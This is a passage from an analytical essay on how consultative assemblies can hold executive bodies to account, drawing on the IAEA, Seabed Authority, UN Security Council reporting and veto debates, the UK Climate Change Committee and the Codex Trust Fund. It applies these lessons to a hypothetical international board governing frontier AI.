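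Approving a budget takes two thirds of the states present and voting, so slightly more than a third can block it. The statute does not limit how often the Conference may return the estimates, and it does not let the Board adopt a budget alone. On paper, this power is therefore stronger than a suspensive veto. But the Conference cannot write its own budget, and its members want inspections and technical help to continue. As with the assembly that loses 8 a month, a long delay would hurt many of them more than it would hurt the Board.

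#### The International Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the seabed beyond national waters, has an Assembly of all members and a Council of 36. A 1994 agreement requires the Assembly to base its decisions on the Council's recommendations when they concern money, administration, or anything for which the Council is also responsible. If the Assembly does not accept a recommendation, it must return the matter to the Council, which must "reconsider the matter in the light of the views expressed by the Assembly".

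The agreement sets no deadline for this and does not limit the number of returns. If a decision cannot take effect without the Assembly, as with the budget, the two bodies could send it back and forth indefinitely unless one of them gave way.

Mining rules are different because, under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the Council adopts them and applies them provisionally until the Assembly approves them or the Council amends them. The Assembly can return the rules, but they stay in force while the Council reconsiders. The Council therefore loses almost nothing per month of delay, so in the earlier formula the largest concession the Assembly can expect is also close to zero. To avoid this, a send-back clause has to state that the measure may not take effect while the executive reconsiders it.

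## Requiring regular reports from the executive

The rules described so far apply when an executive takes a particular decision or receives particular advice. Mandatory reporting requires the executive to account to the consultative body every year for its work, including matters on which it consulted nobody. Meta had promised to answer its Oversight Board's recommendations, but that promise did not apply when the company replaced its fact-checkers without asking the Board. A duty to report every year on its main decisions would have required Meta to explain the change, although only after the event.

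Regular reports also let the recipients check whether earlier promises were kept. In the invented example, the AI board that must publish its reasons would lose 12 by moving to 90 days' notice and 13 by refusing. But it could also accept the recommendation and then do nothing. Suppose it would lose 15 if the assembly found out, and the chance of discovery is 20 per cent. The expected loss is 0.20 × 15 = 3, so a false promise is the board's best option. If a yearly report has to show what became of every accepted recommendation, the chance of discovery might rise to 90 per cent and the expected loss to 13.5. The board then does best to keep its word. Without such a report, a reason-giving rule may encourage false promises, because it penalises only open refusals.

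Anyone drafting a reporting rule has to decide who sets the report's contents, how often the executive must produce one, whether the recipients can question the people who wrote it, and whether it tracks each past recommendation separately.

### Who fixes the contents

Under Article 24(3) of the UN Charter, the Security Council must submit annual reports to the General Assembly, and special reports when necessary. *Security Council Annual Report to the General Assembly*, a history by the research organisation Security Council Report, describes this as the Council's only clear obligation to the Assembly under the Charter. Article 15 requires the reports to include an account of the measures the Council has taken, but a list is enough.

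For decades, the Security Council's reports to the General Assembly did little more than list meetings, letters and documents. By the mid-1990s the report ran to hundreds of pages, which UN staff compiled without any analysis. The United Nations press release *Security Council Lauded by Assembly Members for Better Working Methods, Improved Consultation* (1996) records considerable dissatisfaction despite its title. Germany wanted more analysis in the report, which was still 300 pages long, and Cuba called it "sterile".

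Three weeks later the Assembly tried to set the report's contents itself. A draft resolution from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, called on the Council to include information about its closed consultations and its sanctions committees. It also asked the Council to indicate how far it had taken the Assembly's resolutions into account, which would have given the Assembly a partial record of its influence. The minutes, the United Nations' *General Assembly Official Records, Fifty-first Session, 87th plenary meeting* (1996), show three permanent members of the Council saying they would vote against it. France objected that informal talks cannot have an official record, and that the Council is not an executive body of the Assembly. Britain thought the report was bound to remain "a document of record". The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Report of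 the Security Council* (1996), passed by 111 votes to 4, with 41 abstentions. But the Assembly could not compel the Council to comply, and in 2026 delegations were still asking for better information about closed consultations.

The Council preferred to decide for itself what to change. From 1997 each month's president could publish a personal assessment of the Council's work. In 2002, largely at Singapore's initiative, the Council decided that its members would write an analytical introduction to the report, drafted by the country that presided in July. The first introduction was concise and analytical. According to Security Council Report, later ones more than doubled in length and became less analytical.

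A likely reason is that every country that served on the Council during the year must approve the introduction, so any of them can resist a sentence about its own conduct. The monthly assessments don't need this agreement, but only six of the twelve presidencies in 2025 produced one. Norway suspected that some presidents wrongly believed the assessments needed consensus.

The IAEA's statute gives members stronger formal rights to reports than the UN Charter does. The Board of Governors must prepare an annual report on the agency's affairs and any projects the agency has approved, and the General Conference must consider it. The Conference may also request reports from the Board on any matter relating to the agency's functions, so members can ask for another report if the annual one leaves a gap. The Charter gives the General Assembly no express right to request such reports from the Security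 Council.

Oddly, though, the statute gives the Conference more power over most of the agency's required reports to the United Nations than over the Board's annual report to the Conference. The Conference approves those UN reports and can return them to the Board with recommendations, much as it can return the budget, but it can only "consider" the annual report. The statute also sets no deadline for a report that the Conference requests, and does not require the Board to follow up on the Conference's past recommendations.

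The founding text could list a few subjects that every report must cover and give the assembly a right to request more. The list would keep the executive from reporting only on comfortable subjects, and the right to request would cover unforeseen ones. For an AI body, the list might include decisions taken without consultation and the reasons for them, since no other rule would bring these to the assembly's attention.

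### How often, and how soon afterwards

A report loses much of its value if it arrives late. In a December 2015 note, the UN Security Council (2015) asked UN staff to draft its report to the General Assembly by 15 March, so that the Assembly could debate it in spring. But the Council finished its next three reports in August, when delegations were already preparing for the Assembly's new session. Another note, in 2019, set deadlines of 31 January for the introduction and 30 May for the whole report.

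Security Council Report's *Annual Report of the Security Council to the General Assembly* (2026) describes a much more punctual process. The Council agreed the introduction on 2 February, two days late, and adopted the full report on 22 May. The Assembly debated it on 5 June. India still wanted the debate held earlier in the year, because much can change in the meantime. The debate came seventeen months after any decision the Council took in January 2025. At a frontier AI body, a delay that long could mean debating models that developers have already replaced.

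Reporting more often would help, but the missing monthly assessments suggest that frequent reports must be compulsory. An AI board could publish a brief factual update every quarter and a full report once a year. The full report need not take five months. The UK's Climate Change Committee finished its 2026 assessment of government policy on 27 May and laid the report before Parliament on 24 June.

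Recipients also need time to read the reports. In 2020 the Assembly had almost seven weeks between the Council's adoption of its report and an online debate, and 37 states took part. In 2026 it had two weeks, and 18 delegations spoke. The pandemic made 2020 unusual, so the comparison is only suggestive. The IAEA's Board must send its annual report to members at least a month before the Conference meets.

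### Questioning the authors

Since 2024 the Assembly's president has held an informal meeting each January at which any member state can comment on the Council's work over the past year. At the meeting of 16 January 2026, states asked for more analysis, including analysis of the veto and its effects. Pakistan, that year's drafter, circulated a first draft to Council members shortly afterwards.

Some of the comments reached the final text. The UAE Mission to the UN (2026) noted that the introduction covered several points from the January meeting, including the veto, the choice of the next Secretary-General and a long delay in appointing the chairs of the Council's committees. For the first time, the Council also acknowledged in the introduction that divisions among its members had hindered its work. Special reports on vetoes have had their own chapter since 2024.

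The June debate involved much less exchange. Colombia, which held the Council's presidency that month, introduced the report. The transcript, the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2026), shows that none of the Council's permanent members spoke and that Colombia did not reply to anyone's comments. The sharpest exchange was between India and Pakistan, over Kashmir. The Assembly then "took note" of the report, as it usually does.

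The Assembly's president summarises these debates and sends the summary to the Council. Norway pointed out that the Council had "nowhere to receive this input", because its working group on procedure was not functioning. A right to comment has little effect unless someone in the body receiving the comments is responsible for reading them.

British MPs can directly question the people who wrote a report. The Environmental Audit Committee's *Progress on climate change mitigation* (2026) announced a public hearing on 9 September with the Climate Change Committee's chief executive and its acting director for net zero. An MP who gets a vague answer can ask again. An AI body could require the board's chair to attend the assembly's debate, answer questions there, and reply in writing within a few weeks to any questions that need research.

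### Tracking recommendations one by one

The Climate Change Committee differs from the other two cases because the adviser writes the report. It is an independent body that advises on cutting emissions under the Climate Change Act 2008. Each year it reports to Parliament on the government's progress, and the government must publish a reply.

In June 2025 the Climate Change Committee made 43 priority recommendations to the UK government and 52 to the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The UK government replied that October, with tables of each department's responses. The Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) grades what has happened since. The Scottish grades come from a separate review in January 2026.

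| Government | Recommendations | Good or moderate progress | Insufficient or no progress | Too early to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 43 | 21 | 21 | 1 |
| Scotland | 18 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Wales | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Northern Ireland | 18 | 4 | 14 | 0 |

The UK government made good progress on only 8 of the 43 recommendations, moderate progress on 13, some but insufficient progress on 17, and no progress on 4.

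Every recommendation has a reference number, and the Committee publishes a justification for each grade. R2025-046 was to make electricity cheaper. The government had removed some policy costs from electricity bills and could fairly have reported that it had acted, but the Committee graded this as insufficient because electricity was still too expensive relative to gas for many homes to recover the cost of a heat pump. The Committee found no progress on R2025-064, a programme to cut emissions from public buildings, and the main funding scheme was ending.

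The Committee welcomes policies that differ from its recommendations, as long as they would cut emissions by a similar amount, so its tracking does not turn advice into orders. It complained that in many areas the government had neither followed the advice nor proposed an alternative.

These grades are more useful than Meta's 80 per cent, which counts promises to explore, but they measure the government's progress, not the Committee's influence. The government made good progress on expanding renewable power, for instance, but it may have wanted to do that anyway. The same doubt applies to the Seventh Carbon Budget, a legal limit on emissions around 2040. The government proposed the level the Committee had recommended, and *'A decisive moment'* (Holder, 2026) reports that the House of Commons approved it comfortably despite Conservative and Reform opposition.

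### Whether reports change anything

In 1996 the United States argued that working out how far the Council's actions reflected the Assembly's recommendations could take up time and energy that members should spend on resolving conflicts. It added that other Council members had invited supporters of analytical reports to draft one, but they had produced no examples. Even countries that want a better report have lost patience with the present one. In 2024 India described the annual debate as a "ritual without much substance", a phrase Firstpost used as its headline.

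The Council's latest report is good evidence for this objection, because member states got the Council to acknowledge a problem but not to fix it. In 2025 the Council did not appoint the chairs of its committees, some of which oversee sanctions, until 29 May. It admitted in the report's introduction that the delay had "significantly hindered" its work. Yet when the Assembly met in June 2026, the Council had still not agreed on that year's chairs, already a longer delay than in 2025.

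The Climate Change Committee's reports get more use, at least in argument. In 2024 a new government took office two weeks before one was published. Its reply, the UK Government's *Accelerating to net zero*, quoted the finding that only a third of the cuts needed for the 2030 target had credible plans behind them, and blamed the previous government. Governments readily quote criticism of their rivals, so this proves little about influence. But in 2026 the Committee put the share with credible plans at 44 per cent and criticised that same government for a plan that would miss the 2030 target. Because the Committee makes the same assessment each year, a government that has quoted one result cannot easily dismiss the next.

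It is unclear whether the tracking caused any of the progress. Finding out would require a comparison with similar recommendations that nobody tracked. The objection is largely right about reports that the executive writes by consensus and nobody has to act on. It is weaker against a report in which someone outside the executive grades each promise and the executive has to reply. The UK Government's *Government responses to the Committee on Climate Change (CCC) annual progress reports* (2016), a web page that officials update, lists a reply to every report from 2019 to 2025.

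The recipients' power to act on a report probably matters more than the report's quality. Parliament can change the law or bring down the government. The General Assembly elects ten of the Council's fifteen members, though never the five permanent ones, and this may explain some of smaller states' interest in the report. Australia, a candidate for a seat in 2029, used the 2026 debate to call for more transparency. IAEA members receive the annual report a month before the session at which they elect part of the Board, so they can use it when they vote. An AI board's report should likewise arrive shortly before the assembly makes a decision that matters to the board, such as an election or a vote on funding.

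Council members spend much of their effort on the report agreeing on its wording. In 2026 they had to negotiate how to describe their work on Ukraine, the Middle East and Western Sahara. An AI board could avoid some of this by letting members attach their own statements, and its staff could publish the list of meetings online throughout the year. The report can track a promise in a line or two, such as "The assembly asked for 90 days' notice. The board accepted in March and promised a rule by September. The notice period is still 30 days."

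## Triggering a debate automatically: the General Assembly and Security Council vetoes

When the General Assembly debated the Security Council's latest annual report, some of the decisions in it were seventeen months old. A *standing trigger*, a rule that automatically starts a debate or review when a stated event occurs, lets a consulted body respond within days, without a vote on whether to hold the debate. The Assembly has had such a rule for Security Council vetoes since April 2022. The debates have taken place on time but have led to very little.

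### The veto and the attempts to restrain it

The Security Council needs nine votes from its fifteen members to adopt a resolution. Any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block a resolution by voting against it, unless the matter is procedural. Many smaller states objected to this veto at the UN's founding conference in 1945. Tom Connally, a US senator, told them that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but would also have to admit "We tore up the Charter". He then tore up a copy. The major powers would not have joined the UN without a veto.

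By the end of 2025, permanent members had cast 320 vetoes on 264 drafts and amendments, according to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026). Abolishing the veto would require all five permanent members to ratify a change to the Charter, so reformers have tried to discourage its use. In 2012 five small states, including Liechtenstein and Singapore, proposed that any permanent member casting a veto should explain it. They withdrew their draft after the UN's chief lawyer advised that it needed two thirds of the Assembly and the permanent members opposed it. In 2015 states launched two voluntary pledges of restraint when a veto would block action against mass atrocities. China, Russia and the United States have joined neither.

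Liechtenstein then led work on a plan that the Assembly could carry out by itself. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine. The 83 co-sponsors included France, Britain and the United States. Security Council Report suggests that these three had little to lose by supporting it. France and Britain had not cast a veto since 1989, and many American vetoes concerned Israel and the Palestinians, which the Assembly already debated often.

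### Resolution 76/262, clause by clause

The text, the UN General Assembly's *Standing mandate for a General Assembly debate when a veto is cast* (2022), has five operative paragraphs.

1. The President of the Assembly "shall convene a formal meeting" within 10 working days of a veto, to debate the situation that the vetoed draft concerned. This does not apply if the Assembly meets on the same situation in an *emergency special session*, a separate procedure for matters on which the Council is deadlocked.
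2. The permanent members that cast the veto come first on the list of speakers.
3. The Assembly *invites* the Council to send it a special report on the veto at least 72 hours before the debate.
4. "Use of the veto" becomes a standing item on the Assembly's agenda.
5. Until that item took effect in the next session, debates would take place under an existing one.

The resolution places a firm duty only on the Assembly's President. The Council receives only an invitation because the Assembly cannot give it orders. No state has to explain its veto, although many people think the resolution requires it. Even so, as of March 2026, every permanent member that had cast a veto had chosen to speak at the debate. The resolution also leaves open what the Assembly should do after the debate.

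### The record so far

A table in United Nations University's *The Veto Initiative* (2024), last updated on 30 August 2026, lists 20 occasions since the resolution when one or more permanent members cast a veto. The Assembly debated 14 of these cases and took up the other six in emergency special sessions. It adopted no resolution in any of the 14 debates.

Two more vetoes followed. On 17 September China and Russia blocked a US draft that would have kept a panel of experts monitoring sanctions on Iran. On 30 October Russia blocked another US draft, which would have supported Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara and closed the UN peacekeeping mission there the following April. The Assembly debated Iran on 1 October and Western Sahara on 10 and 11 November. García's *La Asamblea General de la ONU deja al descubierto las diferencias* (2026) reports that the Assembly took no decision on the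 first day of the Western Sahara debate. The second day ended with speakers still waiting and no date set to continue, according to *La Asamblea General deja sin concluir el debate sobre el veto ruso* (2026), a report by the advocacy site No te olvides del Sahara Occidental.

Totals differ from source to source, mainly because people count different things.

| What is counted | April 2022 to 30 August 2026 | September to November 2026 | Total |
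|---|---|---|---|
| Occasions on which permanent members cast a veto | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| Drafts and amendments they defeated | 21 | 2 | 23 |
| Individual vetoes | 25 | 3 | 28 |
| Assembly debates under resolution 76/262 | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| Occasions left to emergency special sessions | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Russia vetoed two amendments on a single day in February 2025, and a joint veto by China and Russia counts as two individual vetoes. The 14 debates filled 28 separate meetings. Unless otherwise stated, the rest of this section counts occasions, as the university's table does.

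Sources can disagree about whether a vote was a veto. After Russia blocked the US draft on Western Sahara, the United States voted against a Russian draft that had only three votes in favour. Western Sahara Resource Watch's *US and Russia veto competing Western Sahara resolutions* calls both votes vetoes. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026) counts only Russia's vote as a veto, because the Russian draft would have failed without the US vote. A drafter should define the triggering event precisely enough to settle such a case.

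The trigger itself has been very reliable. The dates in the table show that, allowing for public holidays, the Assembly opened every debate within ten working days, and it did so again in October and November 2026. Few of the duties described earlier have been kept so consistently. This is probably because one named official has to do one simple thing, without needing any other state's agreement.

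Ten working days can still be too long, and in two cases the mandate had already ended when the Assembly met to discuss it. The Iran panel's mandate was due to expire on 26 September (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026), five days before the Assembly met. The Western Sahara mission's mandate ran out on 31 October, ten days before that debate began.

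### Vetoes before and after 2022

In *Statement by Deputy Permanent Representative Anna Evstigneeva at a UNGA Meeting*, a speech of November 2025, Russia's deputy ambassador argued that the initiative had failed by its own standard. She counted 17 vetoes since the resolution, against six in what she called the analogous period beforehand. But the later period lasted about 43 months and the earlier one, from December 2019 to April 2022, about 29. Vetoes therefore rose from 2.5 to 4.7 a year, which is nearly double rather than almost triple. The university's table lists 19 occasions by the same date, or 5.3 a year.

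Even a doubling is poor evidence about the initiative's effect, because ten of the 20 occasions in the table concerned Israel and the Palestinians, and all ten came after the war in Gaza began in October 2023. Vetoes were also becoming more common long before 2022. Security Council Report counts 30 vetoed drafts in the 25 years to 2014 and 37 in the next ten.

The number of vetoes also depends on how many drafts sponsors put to a vote even though they expect a veto. Since 2022, a sponsor who forces a veto has been guaranteed a debate before the whole UN membership, so the initiative could lead to more vetoes even while working as intended. The figures also leave out any vetoes it deterred.

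A fairer test of whether the rule deters vetoes would compare subjects. The Assembly already had emergency sessions open on Ukraine and on the Palestinian territories, so the new rule added little deterrent to vetoes on those subjects. If the rule worked, vetoes on other subjects should have become rarer relative to vetoes on these two. But the table has only eight occasions on all other subjects, too few to detect a moderate effect.

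### What the debates have changed

A permanent member could always explain its veto inside the Council, but supporters of the initiative can point out that the rest of the UN membership now answers. At the first debate, in June 2022, Costa Rica's delegate said the Assembly was ending the "monologue" between the two bodies. The Council's ten elected members gave their first joint statement in the Assembly in March 2024, after an American veto on Gaza. At the debate on Iran, China blamed the deadlock on the US withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal, and the EU's delegate replied that no state should prevent the Council from functioning properly (Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026)).

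The initiative has also given the Council a regular occasion to send the Assembly special reports. The Council sent one for the October 2025 debate on Gaza and another for the April 2026 debate on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz.

It is harder to find a case where a debate changed what the Council did. The Council twice reached agreement soon after a veto. In July 2022 it renewed cross-border aid to Syria after Russia had vetoed an earlier text, and Denmark partly credited the elected members. In March 2024 it demanded a ceasefire in Gaza for Ramadan, three days after China and Russia vetoed a US draft. But both agreements came before the Assembly debated the veto. The prospect of a debate might have encouraged them, but so might the desire to avoid blame for a humanitarian disaster.

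Evstigneeva argued that the meetings had had no practical effect, had cost about $1 million, and consisted largely of delegates repeating already public statements. Russia has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but supporters of the initiative share some of the frustration. In March 2025 the Assembly's president, Philémon Yang, regretted that vetoes had become more frequent since 2022 and urged members to consider how to make their deliberations "more binding", according to Global Issues' *UN Assembly President calls for just and lasting peace in Ukraine* (2025).

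A review of the first year, Just Security's *The U.N. General Assembly’s Veto Initiative Turns One. Is it Working?*, found that no state at the debates on North Korea and Syria had proposed any action by the Assembly. The Assembly could have recommended sanctions on North Korea, as it once did against South Africa. On Syria, it could have affirmed that purely humanitarian aid is not an unlawful intervention, which would have strengthened the legal case for sending aid across the border without the Council's permission.

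In the inequality used earlier, a debate adds to only one part of R, the damage to reputation. The added damage is probably small for a state that has already accepted the publicity of a veto. It may also shrink as the debates become routine and fewer people follow them.

### Vetoes that nobody casts

The trigger does not work if nobody casts a veto. Sponsors often drop or weaken a draft because they expect a veto. Diplomats call this a *hidden* or *pocket veto*. In April 2023, air strikes by Myanmar's military government killed more than 100 civilians. Britain circulated a draft press statement, which carries much less weight than a resolution, and the Council could not agree even on that. Just Security presumes Britain would have preferred a resolution but knew one could not pass. Because no draft resolution came to a vote, nobody cast a veto and the Assembly did not have to meet.

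Western Sahara may offer an example of both kinds of veto. In October 2025 the Council renewed the peacekeeping mission with a text that favoured Morocco's autonomy plan, and Russia abstained. According to *Russia reveals*, an advocacy article from No te olvides del Sahara Occidental, Russia indicated afterwards that it would have vetoed the text if it had still described the plan as the "only solution". A year later the United States proposed a draft that called autonomy under Morocco the only feasible solution, and Russia vetoed it. If that account is right, the same objection led to a debate in 2026 but not in 2025.

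Just Security advises states to put drafts they know will fail to a vote, so that the Assembly has to meet. But this can mean giving up a weaker text that would have passed. A compromise in 2025 kept the mission in Western Sahara going for another year, but the votes in 2026 failed, which ended the mission after 35 years.

Security Council Report would instead like a think tank or university to record veto threats, noting for each one what the draft contained, who made the threat and how. This would be difficult, since most threats are private and the state concerned may deny it. But the record would at least show how much the official figures leave out, which nobody knows now.

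### Why the emergency sessions did more

The Assembly has been much more active on Ukraine, where it used an older procedure. Under its *Uniting for Peace* resolution of 1950, nine Council members can refer a deadlocked matter to an emergency special session, and no permanent member can veto the referral. A majority of the Assembly can also call such a session. The Assembly's recommendations need a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting.

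The Security Council referred the invasion of Ukraine to the General Assembly in February 2022, just after Russia vetoed a draft resolution on it. Within days the Assembly deplored the invasion and demanded that Russia withdraw, and it later suspended Russia from the UN's Human Rights Council. On 30 September Russia vetoed a draft condemning the referendums it had organised in occupied parts of Ukraine. The Assembly resumed its session on 10 October and declared the referendums invalid two days later. In November it recommended creating a register of the damage caused by the war, and the Council of Europe, a separate organisation of European states, set one up in May 2023.

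None of this ended the war, because the Assembly can only make recommendations. Support within the Assembly also weakened. A resolution on Ukraine won 141 votes in February 2023, but a similar one won only 93 two years later, when the United States voted against it, according to the United Nations. The figure rose to 107 in February 2026, with the United States abstaining (Massoud (2026), in *UN General Assembly backs resolution for lasting peace in Ukraine*). The emergency session on the Palestinian territories also demanded a ceasefire in Gaza in December 2024, after the United States had vetoed a Security Council draft with 14 votes in favour, but the fighting later resumed.

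Just Security attributes the difference to what delegates believe a meeting is for. In an emergency session, they believe the Council has handed its task to them, so they discuss what the Assembly should do, whereas in a veto debate they discuss the veto. There is no legal reason for this. In June 2023, during a long deadlock in the Council, the Assembly set up a body to investigate the fate of missing people in Syria, and it did so without an emergency session.

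Delegates' expectations probably matter, but the choice of subjects may matter more. Emergency sessions exist for conflicts on which many states already want to act and someone has a draft resolution ready. Two other veto debates, on sanctions on Mali and weapons in outer space, never had that support. Ukraine offers a partial comparison, because Russia's veto of two amendments in February 2025 led to an ordinary veto debate instead of an emergency one. That debate produced no resolution, but the Assembly had passed one on Ukraine in its emergency session only the month before, so it had little left to decide.

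### What resolution 79/327 added

In 2023 the Assembly's presidents began writing informal summaries of the veto debates. On 5 September 2025 the Assembly adopted Resolution 79/327, which asks them to continue and to include "recommendations for action" based on the discussion. Mexico and a group of 27 states that campaigns for a more open Council apparently got that phrase included. The resolution also calls on states not to impede action against mass atrocities. Many states wanted that passage to mention the veto, but some permanent members resisted, and the final text does not.

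The debate on the Strait of Hormuz tested the new request. On 7 April 2026 China and Russia vetoed a draft that demanded an end to Iranian attacks on commercial ships. When the Assembly met nine days later, its president, Annalena Baerbock, asked members to put forward draft resolutions. In its summary, her office suggested that the parties sustain the ceasefire and exercise "maximum restraint", and that the Secretary-General's mediation continue, but no resolution followed. Gaston (2026), in *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session*, points out that the Assembly has often passed resolutions on such measures, and suggests that it missed an opportunity here, just as speakers had called the veto a "missed opportunity".

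Resolution 79/327 therefore improves the process by giving one official the job of turning speeches into proposals. But no one has to put the proposals to a vote, and the Council does not have to answer them. A president who must base proposals on what 193 states have said will also tend to choose ones that few states oppose.

The Assembly could do more without changing the Charter. *Beyond the Veto* (Gaston, 2026) argues that it could use its own authority to preserve some of the work of the Western Sahara mission. Another proposal is a standing working group that would help states prepare a draft resolution after each veto. Critics reply that this would add bureaucracy to something interested states already do themselves. States do prepare drafts for emergency sessions, but they did not do so for any of the first 14 veto debates, so the working group seems worth trying.

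### What a trigger should lead to

In the invented AI body, before the board had to publish reasons, it lost 9 by refusing the assembly's 90-day notice rule and 12 by accepting it. Suppose an automatic debate adds a loss of 2 from bad publicity. The board then loses 11 by refusing, which is still less than 12, so it refuses. If it also has to wait a month while it answers the assembly, at a loss of 5 a month, it loses 16 by refusing and so accepts the rule.

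A trigger clause for such a body might read:

> 1. If the Board refuses an Assembly recommendation, or one member blocks a measure that most of the Board supports, the President of the Assembly shall convene a debate within 10 working days.
> 2. The President shall circulate a draft resolution three days before the debate. Before the debate closes, the Assembly shall adopt a resolution or vote to take no action.
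> 3. The Board shall answer any resolution in writing within 30 days. The disputed decision shall not take effect, and any arrangement it would replace or end shall continue, until the Assembly votes to take no action or the Board answers.
> 4. Three Board members may declare that they withdrew or weakened a draft because they expected another member to block it. The President shall then convene a debate as if that member had blocked it.

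Paragraph 2 gives the assembly a text to vote on, which resolution 76/262 does not. The assembly can still decide to do nothing, but it has to do so openly. A vote carries some risk, because a narrow result would show the board that the assembly is divided, just as falling support in the votes on Ukraine showed division in the General Assembly. The president should therefore be free to circulate a modest draft that most members can support.

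Paragraph 3 deals with arrangements that lapse unless the board renews them. In the Security Council, a permanent member can end a sanctions panel or a peacekeeping mission by blocking its renewal, and the Assembly then meets too late. Under this clause, an expiring inspection programme for frontier models would continue until the board had answered. Without paragraph 3, the clause would add little more than publicity and a letter. Like the duty to respond, the paragraph would need a narrow exception for emergencies.

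Paragraph 4 would make some pocket vetoes public. It might also make private bargaining harder, since a doubt that a member voices could become the subject of a public debate. Requiring three members to make the declaration should discourage its use over minor disagreements.

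## Giving the consulted the time, information and staff to be heard

All the rules described so far assume that the consulted states have read the proposal and formed a view of it. The assembly of the hypothetical AI body relied on evidence that national regulators cannot read the safety tests in 30 days. To produce that evidence, someone had to obtain the tests, time the regulators and report the result before the board decided. States that cannot do such work still have the right to be heard, but they can tell the board little that it does not already know.

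Several things have to go right, and one failure can be enough to waste the rest:

**chance of a useful hearing = chance that papers arrive in time × chance that someone can analyse them × chance that the analysis reaches the people drafting × chance that the decision is still open**

Each chance assumes the earlier steps succeeded. With invented values of 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, a state's chance of a useful hearing is 0.1. Paying for a delegate to attend might raise the third value to 0.9, and the overall chance to 0.18. But if the executive has already decided, the last value is zero, and spending money on the other steps achieves nothing.

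### Consulting while the choice is still open

English courts expect public bodies to consult while their proposals are "at a formative stage", a rule from a 1985 case about school closures in London. Public bodies must also give people enough information and time to respond intelligently.

Britain's return to nuclear power shows what happens when a government consults people without giving them enough information. In 2003 the government promised "the fullest public consultation" before any decision to build new nuclear power stations. It held a general consultation on energy in early 2006 and announced that July that nuclear power should play a role. Greenpeace sued, and in February 2007 the High Court ruled that the government had broken its promise. The court found that the consultation paper contained no real proposals and too little information about costs and waste for people to respond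 intelligently. Tony Blair, the prime minister, replied that the ruling would change the consultation but not the policy. The government consulted again that year, Greenpeace walked out partway through, and in January 2008 ministers approved new stations.

After Blair's remark, responses to the second consultation were very unlikely to change the decision. The ministers may still have been right about nuclear power, and an earlier consultation might have ended the same way. As in the isoglucose case, the court could make the executive repeat a step but not reconsider its decision.

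The usual remedy is to give the consulted access to early drafts. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which writes international food standards for 188 countries and the EU, lets its members comment on drafts twice. According to a report from about 2010 for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), members agree to start work on a standard, and the secretariat sends them a first draft for comment. A committee revises the draft, the full Commission reviews it, and members comment again before the final version. A country can therefore object before other members have settled their positions, and later check how its objection was handled.

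Two rounds of consultation take time, which a board facing an urgent risk may not have. Early drafts also give well-staffed lobbyists a head start. Officials can still settle the main points in private before circulating a draft, as they can under a rule that requires them to give reasons. An AI board could shorten the first round by circulating a few pages that set out the options and the evidence for each, and save the full text for the second.

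Papers also have to arrive in time. Latin American countries complained for years about late and poorly translated Spanish versions of Codex documents. A strict rule would start the comment period only when every language version is out, and postpone any item whose papers are late. But a slow translation could then delay an urgent measure. That risk is smaller than it was in 2010, because UN agencies now use AI for translation.

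Codex countries also complained that committees ignored their written comments if nobody attended to defend them. The FAO report acknowledges that some of these countries may just have lost the argument. A public log of what the committee did with each comment would show whether it was ignored or considered and rejected, and would take little work to keep. Absence is especially risky at Codex because the Commission treats silence as acceptance when it adopts a standard.

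### What the Codex Trust Fund achieved

The cost of attending kept many developing countries from taking full part in Codex, according to UN News' *$40 million UN trust fund to help poor countries food safety forum*. In 2003 the FAO and the World Health Organization (WHO) set up the Codex Trust Fund, which began paying delegates' travel and living costs the next year.

Codex members can vote, so the fund's record is only indirect evidence about states that can speak but not vote. If anything, it probably overstates how effective funding would be elsewhere. Governments have strong reasons to attend Codex, since world trade rules direct them to base their food safety measures on its standards.

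The FAO report gives the share of members that attended. The general committees in the table handle subjects that affect many foods, such as labelling.

| Meetings | Industrialised members attending | Developing members attending |
|---|---|---|
| General committees, 2000–03 | 60–70% | 17% |
| General committees, 2006–08 | 60–70% | 25–27% |
| Separate working groups, 2008 | 30–45% | Under 10% |

Developing countries' attendance at the general committees rose by about half, but they still attended at less than half the rate of richer members. The gap was wider in the working groups, where fewer delegates work on a text between the main meetings.

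The fund may not explain all of the increase. Klotz (2018), in *The Nexus between the World Trade Organization and Codex Alimentarius*, compiled attendance at more than 850 committee meetings and found considerably more participants after 1995, when the trade rules took effect. Some poorer countries may have been responding to those rules a decade late. But richer countries had the same reason to attend, and their attendance rate stayed flat after 2000.

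Better evidence comes from countries that lost their funding. The fund required recipients to pay a growing share themselves and stopped supporting them after three to seven years. By about 2010 it had stopped paying for 23 countries, 16 of them in Latin America, and some of those 16 then attended less. Uruguay kept sending people because a national laboratory and the country's meat institute paid. Attendance rose when the money arrived and, in several countries, fell when it stopped, which suggests that the fund helped countries attend.

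The fund was also fairly cheap. It supported more than 2,300 participants by the end of 2015 and trained over 1,200 people, according to FAO figures. It received only $18 million of the $40 million it had sought, according to *The Politics of Regulating Foods for Infants and Young Children*, a study of Codex standards on breast-milk substitutes. That is about $7,800 per participant, including the training.

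There is much less evidence on written comments. The fund aimed to get more countries to attend, put forward national positions and supply scientific data. According to the FAO report, by the end of 2009 it had achieved the first aim, made progress on the second and done little for the third. The report gives no count of comments before and after funding.

The nearest figures come from the International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC), which sets standards to stop plant pests from spreading through trade. It has run regional workshops since 2001 to help countries comment on its drafts. In a survey at four of the 2009 workshops, 48 per cent of respondents said their country had commented on drafts the year before. Respondents listed being more likely to comment as one benefit of attending. But people who have just attended a workshop are poor judges of what their ministry will do next,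 and the FAO report still found countries' comments less effective than they should be.

It is even harder to establish whether the fund changed any standards. An FAO paper records an early request from Latin American delegations for an analysis of the fund's impact as well as attendance statistics. WHO commissioned a final evaluation, which ran from June 2014 to February 2015 and is available online (WHO, 2025). It found that the fund had substantially increased participation, according to *Public health round-up*, a 2015 news column in WHO's *Bulletin*.

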